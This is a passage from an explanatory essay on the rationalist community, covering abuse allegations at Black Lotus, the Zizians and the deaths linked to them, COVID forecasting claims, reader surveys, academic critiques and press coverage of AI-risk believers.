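Most of the disputes described so far damaged people's work, friendships or peace of mind, but two small groups at the community's edge face more serious accusations. Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, an annual festival in the Nevada desert, and former members have accused its leader of abuse. The other group formed around Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who turned against MIRI and CFAR. The authorities have linked this group to six violent deaths. Outsiders call its members Zizians, a name the members reject, and LaSota's lawyers say she denies that she and her friends are a cult.

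### Black Lotus

Brent Dill led Black Lotus, whose members shared ideas based partly on the role-playing game *Mage: the Ascension*. These ideas were supposed to free them from social convention and let them take charge of their lives. The members thought Dill understood the ideas best, which gave him a great deal of control over the group.

According to Brennan, Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and one another. He picked apart the choices of people outside the camp to find the selfish motive, and he pointed out ways that popular outsiders exploited others, or made some up. One interviewee thought this teaching had done more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust people again. The teaching also protected Dill, since members who believed that every outsider was exploiting someone had little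 reason to ask outsiders for advice.

Dill also chose which opinions a doubter heard. If a follower objected to his behaviour, he asked a few of the others to talk to that person. If three of them told him he was in the wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth. This works even when few followers side with the leader. If each follower has a 30% chance of agreeing with him, and he asks four, the chance that at least one agrees is 76%. The doubter hears a sincere opinion from a friend but doesn't know about the three that Dill left out.

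Some members also believed that Dill was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once other people had solved his personal problems. On that view, any amount of time, money or emotional effort spent on him was justified, because the benefit to the world would be greater. The argument resembles the Pascal's Mugging that Karnofsky had rejected in 2012.

Allegations of abuse against Dill became public in 2018, and Brennan calls him an alleged rapist. Brennan writes mainly about life inside the camp and little about how CFAR and others had dealt with earlier warnings. The article is therefore much better evidence of how one man controlled his followers than of whether the community's organisations acted in time.

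Some members have good memories of Black Lotus. One had been in a dead-end job for years when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He was soon working sixteen-hour days with a team of a dozen people, and discovered that he was good at it. Another still cherishes experiences he had there when Dill was away. Brennan concludes that the camp would have been fine without Dill. Former staff of Leverage, by contrast, did not blame any one person for what went wrong there.

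### LaSota's quarrel with MIRI and CFAR

LaSota moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the effective altruists and rationalists. Rents were high, and in 2017 she and some friends set out to live on boats. They bought an old tugboat and sailed it from Alaska to California, but struggled to maintain and eventually abandoned it. LaSota also developed a theory that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values and genders, and that each can be good or evil.

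Anna Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship programme because of LaSota's beliefs and her behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more of its staff raised concerns. By then LaSota had lost faith in the leaders of both organisations, and she and her associates were making several accusations against them.

The gravest allegation was that donors' money had bought a former employee's silence about alleged sexual misconduct by MIRI's leaders. No court has upheld either the claim of misconduct or the claim that a charity paid to hide it. Proof of a payment would not prove the misconduct, because organisations sometimes settle false complaints to avoid a lawsuit. Donors would still have had good reason to ask about any payment, since the Singularity Institute had promised them policies on whistleblowers and conflicts of interest.

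LaSota, who is transgender, also accused the organisations of discriminating against trans women. CFAR did exclude her, but its staff had reasons unrelated to her gender. One employee said that she recruited isolated and very vulnerable trans women, which would be a good reason to keep her away from newcomers. However, the employee worked for an organisation LaSota was attacking, and the claim doesn't show how CFAR treated other trans people. LaSota had also written that trans women were uniquely suited to AI safety research, so she may have thought that rejecting them was dangerous to the world as well as unjust.

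LaSota's complaint about animals was mostly a disagreement over values. She is a vegan who regards eating meat as a severe moral wrong, while MIRI described its goal in terms of what is good for people. If animals matter in their own right, an AI that serves only human wishes might let factory farming continue forever. MIRI's supporters could answer that people who knew more and thought more clearly would want to treat animals well, but this still leaves animals dependent on what people turn out to want. Someone could accept this objection without believing anything else she said about MIRI.

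### The protest of November 2019

In November 2019 LaSota and three others protested at a CFAR retreat in Occidental, California, handing out flyers that criticised the organisation. LaSota and another protester, Emma Borhanian, wore robes and masks, and some attendees felt threatened. A group of children was at the site for a separate event. After an emergency call, police responded in force because they wrongly believed the protesters were armed, and they arrested all four. They then sent in a SWAT team because they thought a fifth protester had a hatchet, but the person turned out to be a maintenance worker.

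The protesters accused CFAR employees of "swatting" them, which means making a false report to bring armed police. But a frightened caller could have made an honest mistake about masked strangers, as the police did about the maintenance worker. The protesters sued Sonoma County, alleging wrongful arrest, excessive force, denial of medication and mockery for being transgender, but the court dismissed the case. In 2026 one of the four pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges, which means accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. That person says they broke off contact with the others in 2022, and nobody has reported any connection between that person and the later killings.

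After the arrests, an anonymous rationalist published a warning about the group, calling it a cult and naming it the "Zizians". This gave newcomers a timely warning, clearer than any that had been given about Leverage. It also made reconciliation less likely.

### Six deaths

The group later moved into trailers and converted trucks on land in Vallejo, California, owned by Curtis Lind, who had kept a boat in the same harbour. During the pandemic some of them allegedly stopped paying rent, and Lind sued. He said that in November 2022, when he was 80, several people attacked him with blades and blinded him in one eye. He shot two of them, killing Borhanian. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder under California law, which can hold people responsible for a death that results from their own crime.

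Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds at their Pennsylvania home on 31 December 2022. Their daughter Michelle had been in contact with LaSota that year. ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026) reports that Michelle Zajko has been charged with first-degree murder. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that a neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car arriving and a voice shouting "Mom!" The district attorney said that Zajko had not acted alone, and that if she did not fire the gun herself, she was "certainly aligned with those who did". Zajko denies any part in the deaths and has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself.

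Lind was stabbed to death on 17 January 2025, before he could testify about the 2022 attack. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a data scientist, and allege that he wanted to prevent the testimony. Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car that Teresa Youngblut was driving in Vermont. Maland died in the shooting that followed, as did Youngblut's passenger, Ophelia Bauckholt. Prosecutors say that Youngblut drew a gun and fired at least twice, and that Bauckholt tried to draw one too.

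Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of what led to the stop. They say agents tried to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" despite knowing that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors, 2026, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*). *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026) quotes a defence lawyer who sees "reasons to question the accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' statements. If the defence is right, the stop may have been improper, but that would not settle who fired first.

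On 28 September 2026, the case had its first hearing in a little over a year, according to *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026). Judge Christina Reiss was worried about how long the government was taking to share its evidence with the defence, and scheduled another hearing for 23 November.

No court had convicted anyone of any of the killings by December 2026.

| Event | Accused | Charge | Stage |
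|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind, November 2022 | Two alleged attackers | Murder of Borhanian, whom Lind shot | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Deaths of the Zajkos, December 2022 | Michelle Zajko | Murder, burglary and conspiracy | Charged in June 2026; she denies involvement |
| Killing of Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Murder | Charged; no verdict |
| Killing of Maland, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Murder, with a possible death sentence | Pleaded not guilty; lawyers still exchanging evidence |
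| Killing of Maland, January 2025 | Michelle Zajko | Providing the gun | Charged; no verdict |
| Arrests in Maryland, February 2025 | LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Trespassing, and illegal possession of guns and drugs | Charged; no verdict |
| Arrests in Maryland, February 2025 | LaSota | Possessing guns as a fugitive (federal) | Pleaded not guilty; judge ordered a review of her fitness for trial |

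The Zizians are often described, accurately, as a group linked to six deaths, but two of the dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were members. LaSota, whom the authorities call the group's leader, faces charges, but none is for a killing.

### From decision theory to escalation

Brennan is certain that the group's violence came from its beliefs, above all from an unusual decision theory in which "you should always escalate when threatened". That theory grew out of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which Roko had used in his argument about a punishing AI. Under most decision theories, people compare the results of the actions they could take now, but under Yudkowsky's they choose as though they were also deciding what anyone who can predict them will expect.

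The difference matters when someone makes a threat. In a 2017 paper on a successor to the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer with information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000. She can predict perfectly whether the victim would pay, and she starts the program only if the answer is yes. Once the threat has arrived, paying looks sensible because $1,000 is much less than $1 million. But the blackmailer threatens only people who would pay, so someone who would refuse never receives the threat and loses nothing.

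The argument depends on how well she predicts. Suppose that she is right 99% of the time:

- A person who would pay receives the threat 99% of the time and loses $1,000 each time, an average of $990.
- A person who would refuse receives it 1% of the time, by mistake, and loses $1 million each time, an average of $10,000.

With these sums, refusing is the better policy only if her predictions are right more than about 99.9% of the time, and hardly anyone can predict another person that well.

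MIRI's researchers often worked with imaginary cases that involved perfect predictors, and their blackmail example supports refusing to pay, not attacking the blackmailer. A reputation for fierce retaliation can also discourage threats, and governments rely on this when they keep nuclear weapons, but it discourages only people who know about it and are free to back down. A police officer who stops a car knows nothing about the driver's decision theory, and a landlord who is owed rent can go to court. Anyone applying the rule also treats a demand as a threat whenever they feel threatened, although a request for overdue rent is not blackmail.

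It is much less clear that this theory explains the deaths. Brennan calls any account of the Zizians' inner workings "inherently speculative", because members cut themselves off from former friends, but then describes the theory's role as beyond doubt. Brennan also writes about the attack on Lind and the Vermont shooting as though the facts were settled, but no jury has heard either case. Prosecutors have suggested that Lind was killed because he was a witness, a much more ordinary motive that requires no interest in decision theory.

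Brennan's main evidence that ideas alone could be enough is Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. However, public records connect him with Youngblut, so he may have had close contact with other people in the group. After his arrest, Snyder dictated to reporters a statement addressed to Yudkowsky, saying he had once been a follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying "Audience should not be a reward for crime".

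### Brennan's explanation

For the August 2025 study, Brennan interviewed ten people connected with Black Lotus, Leverage, the Zizians and similar groups, and spoke to people who remembered the community's early years. The interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. Brennan wanted to know why a community that prizes critical thinking had produced such groups.

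Most of Brennan's interviewees thought that beliefs were the main cause of what happened in such groups. They took pains to disagree with the many academics who treat these beliefs as excuses and say that the real control comes from threats, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning that once an argument has convinced them, they work out everything that follows from it and act accordingly. They also admire agency, a willingness to pursue one's goals by unusual means. These habits helped some of them recognise the danger of COVID-19 early. But a person who acts on an unusual theory gives up the protection of doing what has worked for other people, so it matters much more whether the theory is true.

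Many people who distrust the experts also know they can't do better alone, so they look for someone who can. Jessica Taylor, who knew both Zizians and members of Leverage, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Brennan advises people to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that hurting someone is acceptable. If an argument has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%.

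Fear of AI made this worse by raising the stakes. Someone who expects human extinction within years may find it hard to care about an ordinary job, but few people have the skills to work on AI safety. Brennan describes people who believed their psychological problems kept them from helping and who would do anything to fix those problems. Believing the stakes are this high can also make trivial matters seem enormous. A person familiar with the Zizians thought it could also make a gunfight with police feel no more exceptional than an argument about who washed the dishes.

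Isolation left the groups with fewer outsiders who might have objected. Groups often isolated themselves, but Brennan thinks other rationalists sometimes contributed. At parties, members of unpopular organisations had to defend or apologise for their work instead of making small talk, so they went to fewer parties. Brennan advises people not to attack a friend's group and to keep having normal conversations with the friend. This is hard to do when the group may be dangerous. If CFAR's staff feared for the safety of other guests, they could hardly have kept inviting LaSota for her own good.

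When Brennan asked people how they had spent their days, the clearest finding was that groups that went wrong had talked endlessly about psychology and one another, while groups that went well had worked on tasks that could visibly succeed or fail. One person from a group that went wrong recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign that someone meant to let down their comrades. Brennan thinks this difference partly explains why CFAR did less damage than Leverage. CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and kept those that seemed to make people happier and better off. Salamon was more critical and thought CFAR had relied too much on such impressions.

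### The comparison with Benton House

Benton House is Brennan's best evidence that high demands and vulnerable members are not enough to ruin a group. Mike Blume was lonely, unemployed and at a low point when he joined the community. His housemates used his belief in the cause to help him become more independent. His mood improved, he found work as a programmer, and he now gives money to AI safety and global health, though he says that nobody can keep up with such demands for ever. At Leverage, by contrast, some people relied so heavily on the organisation for food, housing, transport and even handling their post that they felt helpless after leaving.

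Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups inside and outside the community, has seen people come out of the same organisation with very good and very bad experiences. She thinks one of the main differences is whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. One interviewee thought that early rationalists had helped people become that secure and then "pulled the ladder up behind them", preferring the company of people who were already doing well. Brennan isn't sure, since the early community also failed some people and the present one supports many.

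### How far the explanation goes

The comparison with Benton House relies on one successful house and on people who already knew how each group had turned out. Brennan may also have reversed cause and effect. Housemates who are already quarrelling will spend more hours discussing their relationships, and people who are doing well find it easier to take on a practical project. Long conversations might therefore be a good warning sign without being the main cause of a group's problems.

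Practical work did not always protect people either. Black Lotus had to build a camp by a deadline, and everyone could see the result, but this did not stop Dill from mistreating members. LaSota and her friends had to deal with practical problems at sea when they sailed a tugboat down the Pacific coast. One of Brennan's interviewees, who had noticed how often rationalists form inward-looking groups, did not think the Zizians fitted that pattern, but Brennan, having heard the other interviewees, thinks they more or less do.

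No one knows whether rationalists form more of these groups than other people do. There is no figure for other Californians of the same age and circumstances to compare with Brennan's half a dozen. Many people in the Bay Area were exploring their minds together long before LessWrong existed. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and murder are common enough elsewhere, but a murder case that involves decision theory attracts far more attention. To settle the question, someone would have to list rationalist houses and projects as they form, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and compare them with start-ups, churches and activist households whose members are equally young, idealistic and short of money.

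## Forecasts, surveys and outside scholarship as evidence

Much of what outsiders know about MIRI, CFAR and Leverage comes from people who worked there or knew someone who did. Anyone can check a dated prediction against what happened without relying on such accounts. If the Sequences teach people to form more accurate beliefs, their readers should answer questions about the world more accurately than similar people do. Rationalists often cite the COVID-19 pandemic as proof that they do.

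### COVID-19

On 27 February 2020 the rationalist writer Jacob Falkovich, who had already sold a tenth of his shares, told readers of his blog, Putanumonit, to stock up on food, soap and medicine. In *Seeing the Smoke* (2020) he argued that most people would rather get sick than look strange. The title refers to the fire experiment that Yudkowsky had cited in 2017 when arguing against waiting for a clearer signal about AGI. Falkovich credited "Rationality" with teaching him to react, called the pandemic an exam, and said he was submitting his answer "for reality to grade".

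Almost six years later, the EA Forum user Yarrow (2025), in *Did LessWrong call covid 19 early*, compared the dates of LessWrong's covid posts with polls, newspapers and official warnings, and concluded that the community's belief in its own foresight was "a complete myth". The table adds a few events from other accounts.

| Date in 2020 | Rationalists and effective altruists | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
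| 24–28 January | An EA Forum post argues that people should worry | 37% of Americans are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US |
| 2 February | | *The New York Times* reports that leading experts expect a pandemic |
| 17 February | Yudkowsky asks how markets should react to a looming pandemic | |
| 25 February | LessWrong's top answer on when CFAR should cancel a workshop relies on official US guidance | US health officials warn of severe disruption, and San Francisco declares an emergency |
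| 26 February | | Canada's health minister advises people to store food and medicine |
| 28 February | LessWrong carries Falkovich's warning | Parts of Italy are already in lockdown |

Yarrow is largely right about the forum. Falkovich told readers he was giving them permission to prepare, but US officials had asked people to prepare two days earlier. MIT Technology Review's *How to prepare for the coronavirus covid19* gave similar advice that week. LessWrong nevertheless curated Falkovich's post and later listed it among the best of 2020.

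However, posts are an incomplete record of what people did, and some rationalists may have acted early without posting about it. Falkovich wrote that by early February several were preparing seriously and cancelling large gatherings, and a commenter on Yarrow's audit had heard that some chose whom to be locked down with. But concern was not widespread in January. A participant in a rationalist forecasting tournament in mid-January recalled that only one participant thought the virus more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

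Some experts also recognised the danger early. Windows on Theory's *Experts shmexperts* (2020) compares tweets by epidemiologists at Imperial College London with those of Robin Hanson, the economist who had started Overcoming Bias. On 25 January the epidemiologists estimated that each patient infected 2.6 others. At that rate, one case leads to about 14,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection, so a small number of cases was no reason to relax. Hanson correctly expected the virus to spread widely, but until 13 February he added nothing readers could not have learned from the experts. The next day he proposed deliberately infecting volunteers. The blogger picked one institute and one contrarian, so the comparison doesn't show whether experts or contrarians do better in general.

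Scott Alexander made a more modest claim for the community. In Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), he gave himself a B-minus. He noted that even "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, had on 20 February given only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 coronavirus cases within a month, which then happened. Alexander thought that the people who had responded well, including Yudkowsky and Kelsey Piper, may have had no better estimate of the danger than others but had reacted more sensibly to the same estimate. Piper wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible, and in a later article she urged people to buy essential food and supplies.

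The reasoning is sound. Falkovich put the price of a month's dry food and disinfectant wipes at $100. If the chance of a pandemic is 10%, these supplies are worth buying if they would be worth more than $1,000 to the family in a pandemic. The threshold is lower if the family will eat the food anyway. But this defence is hard to test, because someone who advises preparing for every threat will be right about the real ones. Alexander also praised the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who in 2014 had quoted an official projection of a million Ebola cases, when there turned out to be about 30,000. He did not count this against her, since she had warned only of what might happen. By the same rule, her warning about COVID-19 cannot count as a successful prediction.

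Readers told Alexander that he had been unfair to official sources, and that many of the people he praised had got it right only in late February or March, when some of the press had too. He apologised in Slate Star Codex's *Open Thread 152* for not having the energy to correct his account. He also pointed out that opinions about any threat range from complacent to alarmist, so somebody will always turn out to have been right, and that what matters is whether anyone could have identified those people beforehand.

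### What a fair score would need

One successful prediction is weak evidence, even when the person really did make it. Suppose ten new diseases appear and one becomes a pandemic. Ruth gives each disease a 20% chance of becoming one, and Tom gives each 3%. A forecast's Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

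- On the pandemic, Ruth scores 0.64 and Tom 0.94.
- On each of the other nine diseases, Ruth scores 0.04 and Tom about 0.001.
- Averaged over all ten, Ruth scores 0.100 and Tom 0.095.

People who remember only the pandemic will think Ruth is the better forecaster, although Tom's average Brier score is slightly better. Alexander's point was that the score is not enough to decide whose advice to follow, because failing to foresee a pandemic does far more harm than buying food unnecessarily. But a community that claims to have more accurate beliefs must also count the nine cases people forget.

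A fair test would use questions chosen before the answers were known, include every participant's forecasts, and compare them with forecasts that other people made on the same day. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a small contest that met some of these conditions. In April 2020 Alexander made predictions about the pandemic, and two LessWrong users, Zvi Mowshowitz and Bucky, answered the same questions. Mowshowitz had the advantage of seeing Alexander's answers first. All three were rationalists, so the contest did not compare rationalists with outsiders.

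Yarrow suggested a better comparison group, such as computer science students at Berkeley who have never heard of LessWrong. Without one, an observer can't separate the effect of the Sequences from that of being clever, educated and online. Even a real difference might have a simple social cause. Rationalists who worried about the virus had friends who did too, and one of Falkovich's readers observed that people in conformity experiments resist the majority far more easily when one other person agrees with them.

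In April 2020 Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher and effective altruist, said that many effective altruists he knew had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" on COVID-19, especially compared with other non-experts. But he complained that people without relevant training were confidently making proposals after half an hour's thought and rediscovering what was in the textbooks. He thought the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of them. He also said that other specialists found the discussion so infuriating that they were withdrawing from it.

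Some members built a useful website, microCOVID, that estimated the risk of everyday activities. They released it to the public in August 2020, after several similar calculators had appeared. But *How we failed*, a self-critical EA Forum post, says that the community was slow to change its behaviour as estimates of the risk improved, and slow to resume fairly safe outdoor activities even after vaccination.

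### The Bank of Japan

Critics' own favourite example comes from Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which argues that an outsider can sometimes know better than the experts, particularly when the experts gain little by being right. One of his two main examples was Japan's central bank. In the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he explains that he had read several economists and decided to trust those who said the bank was creating too little money. He believed this mistake had cost Japan trillions of dollars in real economic growth. The bank changed its policy in 2013, and Yudkowsky reported that real growth immediately reached 2.3% "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP" (real gross domestic product, or output adjusted for inflation).

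In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) found from official figures that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the worldwide recession several years earlier. Output grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation did not stay near the Bank of Japan's 2% target, at least until 2022.

Scott Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky had relied on most, replied that the new policy probably had helped and that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. He argued that Japan's workforce was growing more slowly, so even steady growth could be a sign of success. But he thought "trillions of dollars" was excessive. Other readers said the example only illustrated a theory about incentives, which could be true even if the example was wrong. Barnett agreed with most of the book but objected that Yudkowsky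 had used the example to show that a careful reader can pick the right blogger and be confident in the choice.

Yudkowsky may well have picked the right economist, but he was wrong to announce that events had confirmed his view. The official statistics showed that they had not, at least not in the way he described. Failing to check them went against the habit he taught, and was worse than making a wrong forecast. Still, critics who collect his mistakes are selecting examples just as his admirers do, and one error cannot show how often he is wrong. LessWrong handled the affair better. Barnett published his criticism there and readers took it seriously, although one later complained that the site had no good way to attach corrections to influential old texts.

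Early concern about AI is harder to score than either example, because it contains several predictions. Rationalists expected AI to become extremely powerful, and events have supported them on that. They also warned that it could kill everyone, which nobody can yet score. They were not the first to worry. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they became more capable. The rationalists did more than Wiener to organise and fund work on the problem, but that achievement of their institutions is separate from the accuracy of their forecasts and the dispute over AI timelines.

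### Reader surveys

Surveys can reach hundreds or thousands of people who never wrote a memoir or a complaint. They can also test calibration, meaning whether a person is right as often as their confidence implies. If someone answers 100 questions and is 80% sure of each answer, about 80 should be correct. If only 65 are, the person is overconfident. Good calibration does not require much knowledge, since someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions and always claims 50% confidence will be well calibrated.

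Alexander also surveyed LessWrong users about cryonics, which means freezing a dead person's brain in the hope that a future society can revive them. Frequent users, many of whom had paid for it in advance, gave it a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in cryonics gave it 15%. Alexander concluded that the frequent users were better at acting on a small probability, since a 12% chance of a very long life might be worth the price.

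The regulars were slightly more sceptical than the others, which counts a little against the idea that LessWrong makes people credulous. It doesn't show that their estimate was right, since nobody has been revived and Alexander acknowledged that both figures might be much too high. The groups may also have differed in other ways. People are more likely to pay for cryonics if they have spare money and friends who have signed up, however well they reason about probability.

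Surveys can help correct guesses about who the community's readers are. In *Rat Traps*, Han, a long-time reader who never joined the community, cites a 2024 survey of Astral Codex Ten's audience in which about 35% called themselves liberal, 30% social democratic and 20% libertarian. Despite the community's reputation for libertarianism, libertarians are a minority of the blog's readers by these figures. The survey does not show what staff at MIRI or CFAR believed, or which opinions received the most attention.

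A large sample does not make such figures representative. The 1,636 people who answered LessWrong's 2013 survey chose to take part. If they had been a random sample of readers, the share who had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel would probably be accurate to within about two percentage points, but self-selection can cause a larger error. Suppose a blog has 1,000 contented readers and 500 critical ones, and 10% of the contented readers answer a survey but only 4% of the critics do. The survey will count 100 contented readers and 20 critics, so critics will seem to be a sixth of the audience when they are a third. People who left after a bad experience are the least likely to answer, and they know the most about the charges against the organisations.

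### Academic studies

Social scientists have been more interested in how the community spreads its ideas than in whether the ideas are true. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace how effective altruism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) and AI safety brought several communities together. They describe four ways in which the field develops its ideas and passes them on:

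- career advice and web forums
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

The four can reinforce one another. A student may read a forecast on a forum, take career advice based on it, and then enter a competition whose prizes come from people who believe the forecast. The student may meet few people who disagree, even if everyone involved is honest. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed and some of her colleagues worked, says that members of the community are spread across industry, universities and policy organisations, so they will continue to influence public debate.

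Ahmed and colleagues studied one community closely and did not examine others in the same depth, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Economists and physicists also have career networks, papers and prizes. In a network analysis of over 6,000 papers, researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics (which is mostly about the present harms of AI) connected mainly with their own side, which suggests that the separation is not peculiar to the rationalists. But they built more of their institutions outside universities than most fields do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about extinction freed themselves from academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths. MIRI's private research, for example, had no outside reviewers.

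The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a far more hostile argument. They coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of transhumanism, extropianism (an early, optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that superhuman AI will transform the world), cosmism (the hope of spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority). According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they did so while Torres was curating a series on eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

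In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century British and American eugenicists. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those building AGI, and that companies talk about "safety" to avoid accountability for harm. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test, instead of machines meant to do everything. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in the field.

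In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label "TESCREAL" explains anything, and treats it as a name for a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. The label hides large disagreements. MIRI wants governments to stop progress towards AI smarter than people, while AI companies are trying to build it, and many effective altruists give their money to malaria charities. If all of them belong to one movement, it is hard to explain why they oppose one another.

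The history is also weaker evidence than it looks. Eugenicists invented some standard methods of modern statistics, and those methods work regardless of their origin. To show that prejudice is widespread among rationalists today, a researcher would need evidence about current members. There is some evidence of this kind. Writers sympathetic to the community admit that it has given bad ideas a hearing, and Han, for example, says that some members take extreme right-wing thinkers more seriously than those thinkers deserve. But this evidence concerns individuals and what the forums tolerate, and it doesn't show that MIRI misled donors or that CFAR harmed its staff.

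Neither study involved several years of anthropological fieldwork inside a workplace. Such fieldwork would give the most direct evidence of whether staff could safely disagree with their leaders, especially if it began before anyone had made an accusation.

### Reporters and polemicists

Journalists can do part of this work by interviewing people on several sides, asking for documents and giving the accused a chance to reply. Relations between the rationalists and the press have been poor since June 2020, when Alexander deleted his blog, Slate Star Codex, because *The New York Times* was preparing a profile that would reveal his surname. Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, a critical introduction to the movement, says that over 8,000 people signed a petition on his behalf. Alexander returned in January 2021 with a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, under his real name, and the newspaper published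 its profile the next month.

The quarrel was about both privacy and how to describe the community. Someone could think the newspaper did not need Alexander's surname and still find its other criticisms fair. Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who covered the affair for *The New Yorker*, wrote that rationalists had "given safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas". The petition is good evidence of Alexander's popularity. Former employees who criticised MIRI or CFAR had far fewer than 8,000 supporters, and that difference matters when readers decide whose account to believe.

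Ellen Huet's 2023 reporting for *Bloomberg Businessweek* bears more directly on harm. She interviewed women who alleged sexual misconduct and abuse in the Bay Area community, and argued that its admiration for extremes can "provide cover for destructive or despicable behavior". Such reporting can establish that several people independently describe similar treatment, but not how common the treatment was, because reporters look for people with something to report. It is evidence about the individuals concerned and the social scene around them, and about an organisation only where its leaders knew of a complaint or should have acted on one. Later articles that repeat Huet's findings, such as Kleske's introduction, which quotes her several times, add no further witnesses.

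Much more coverage followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon warned in a post that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and more than a hundred million people saw the post within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, confirmed that colleagues held this belief. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that Coxon had spent formative years in London's rationalist circles.

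That discovery was relevant because a researcher's resignation in alarm reveals less about what they saw inside the company if they already feared AI. If they had no earlier fear, something there probably changed their mind. An earlier fear doesn't make the warning false, and people who fear a technology may notice dangers that others overlook.

Some commentators went much further. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, alleged a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt and that Coxon is a skilled researcher. Coxon belongs to a network that shares his fear, which is consistent with such a strategy, but many people with no strategy would have the same friends. A month later Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*,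 called everyone else in the field a smokescreen for Yudkowsky's circle. Hardly any fact about the wider field could count against that claim, because any respectable researcher can be counted as part of the smokescreen.

*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) is also a polemic, but a more careful one. Duncan, a software engineer, links to his sources and says that the people he describes are a social scene, not a secret society. After recounting Coxon's resignation, he describes a winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where the organiser told nearly five hundred people, "I don't think we're gonna make it". This description conveys how frightened some members are, but it is much less useful for judging whether they are right, or what MIRI and CFAR did ten years earlier.

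Claims also changed as they spread. Two days after Duncan's essay appeared, the Chinese news site Huxiu published a version of it, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026). In this version Coxon warns of extinction by the end of the century, not the decade. Duncan had written that members of a splinter group "have been linked to six deaths". Huxiu's summary says that the group grew out of CFAR's practices and caused at least six killings. But no court had convicted anyone, and CFAR had stopped inviting the group's leader years before the first death. The summary also sensibly proposes that people who assess AI risks should have to declare their interests and let outsiders repeat their work.

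In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, published in Talking Points Memo, the American political journalist Josh Marshall says that he is not qualified to judge the dangers of AI. He finds the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism absurd, and it troubles him that so many of the people warning about AI believe in them. But he adds that this does not justify concluding that "AI is fine".
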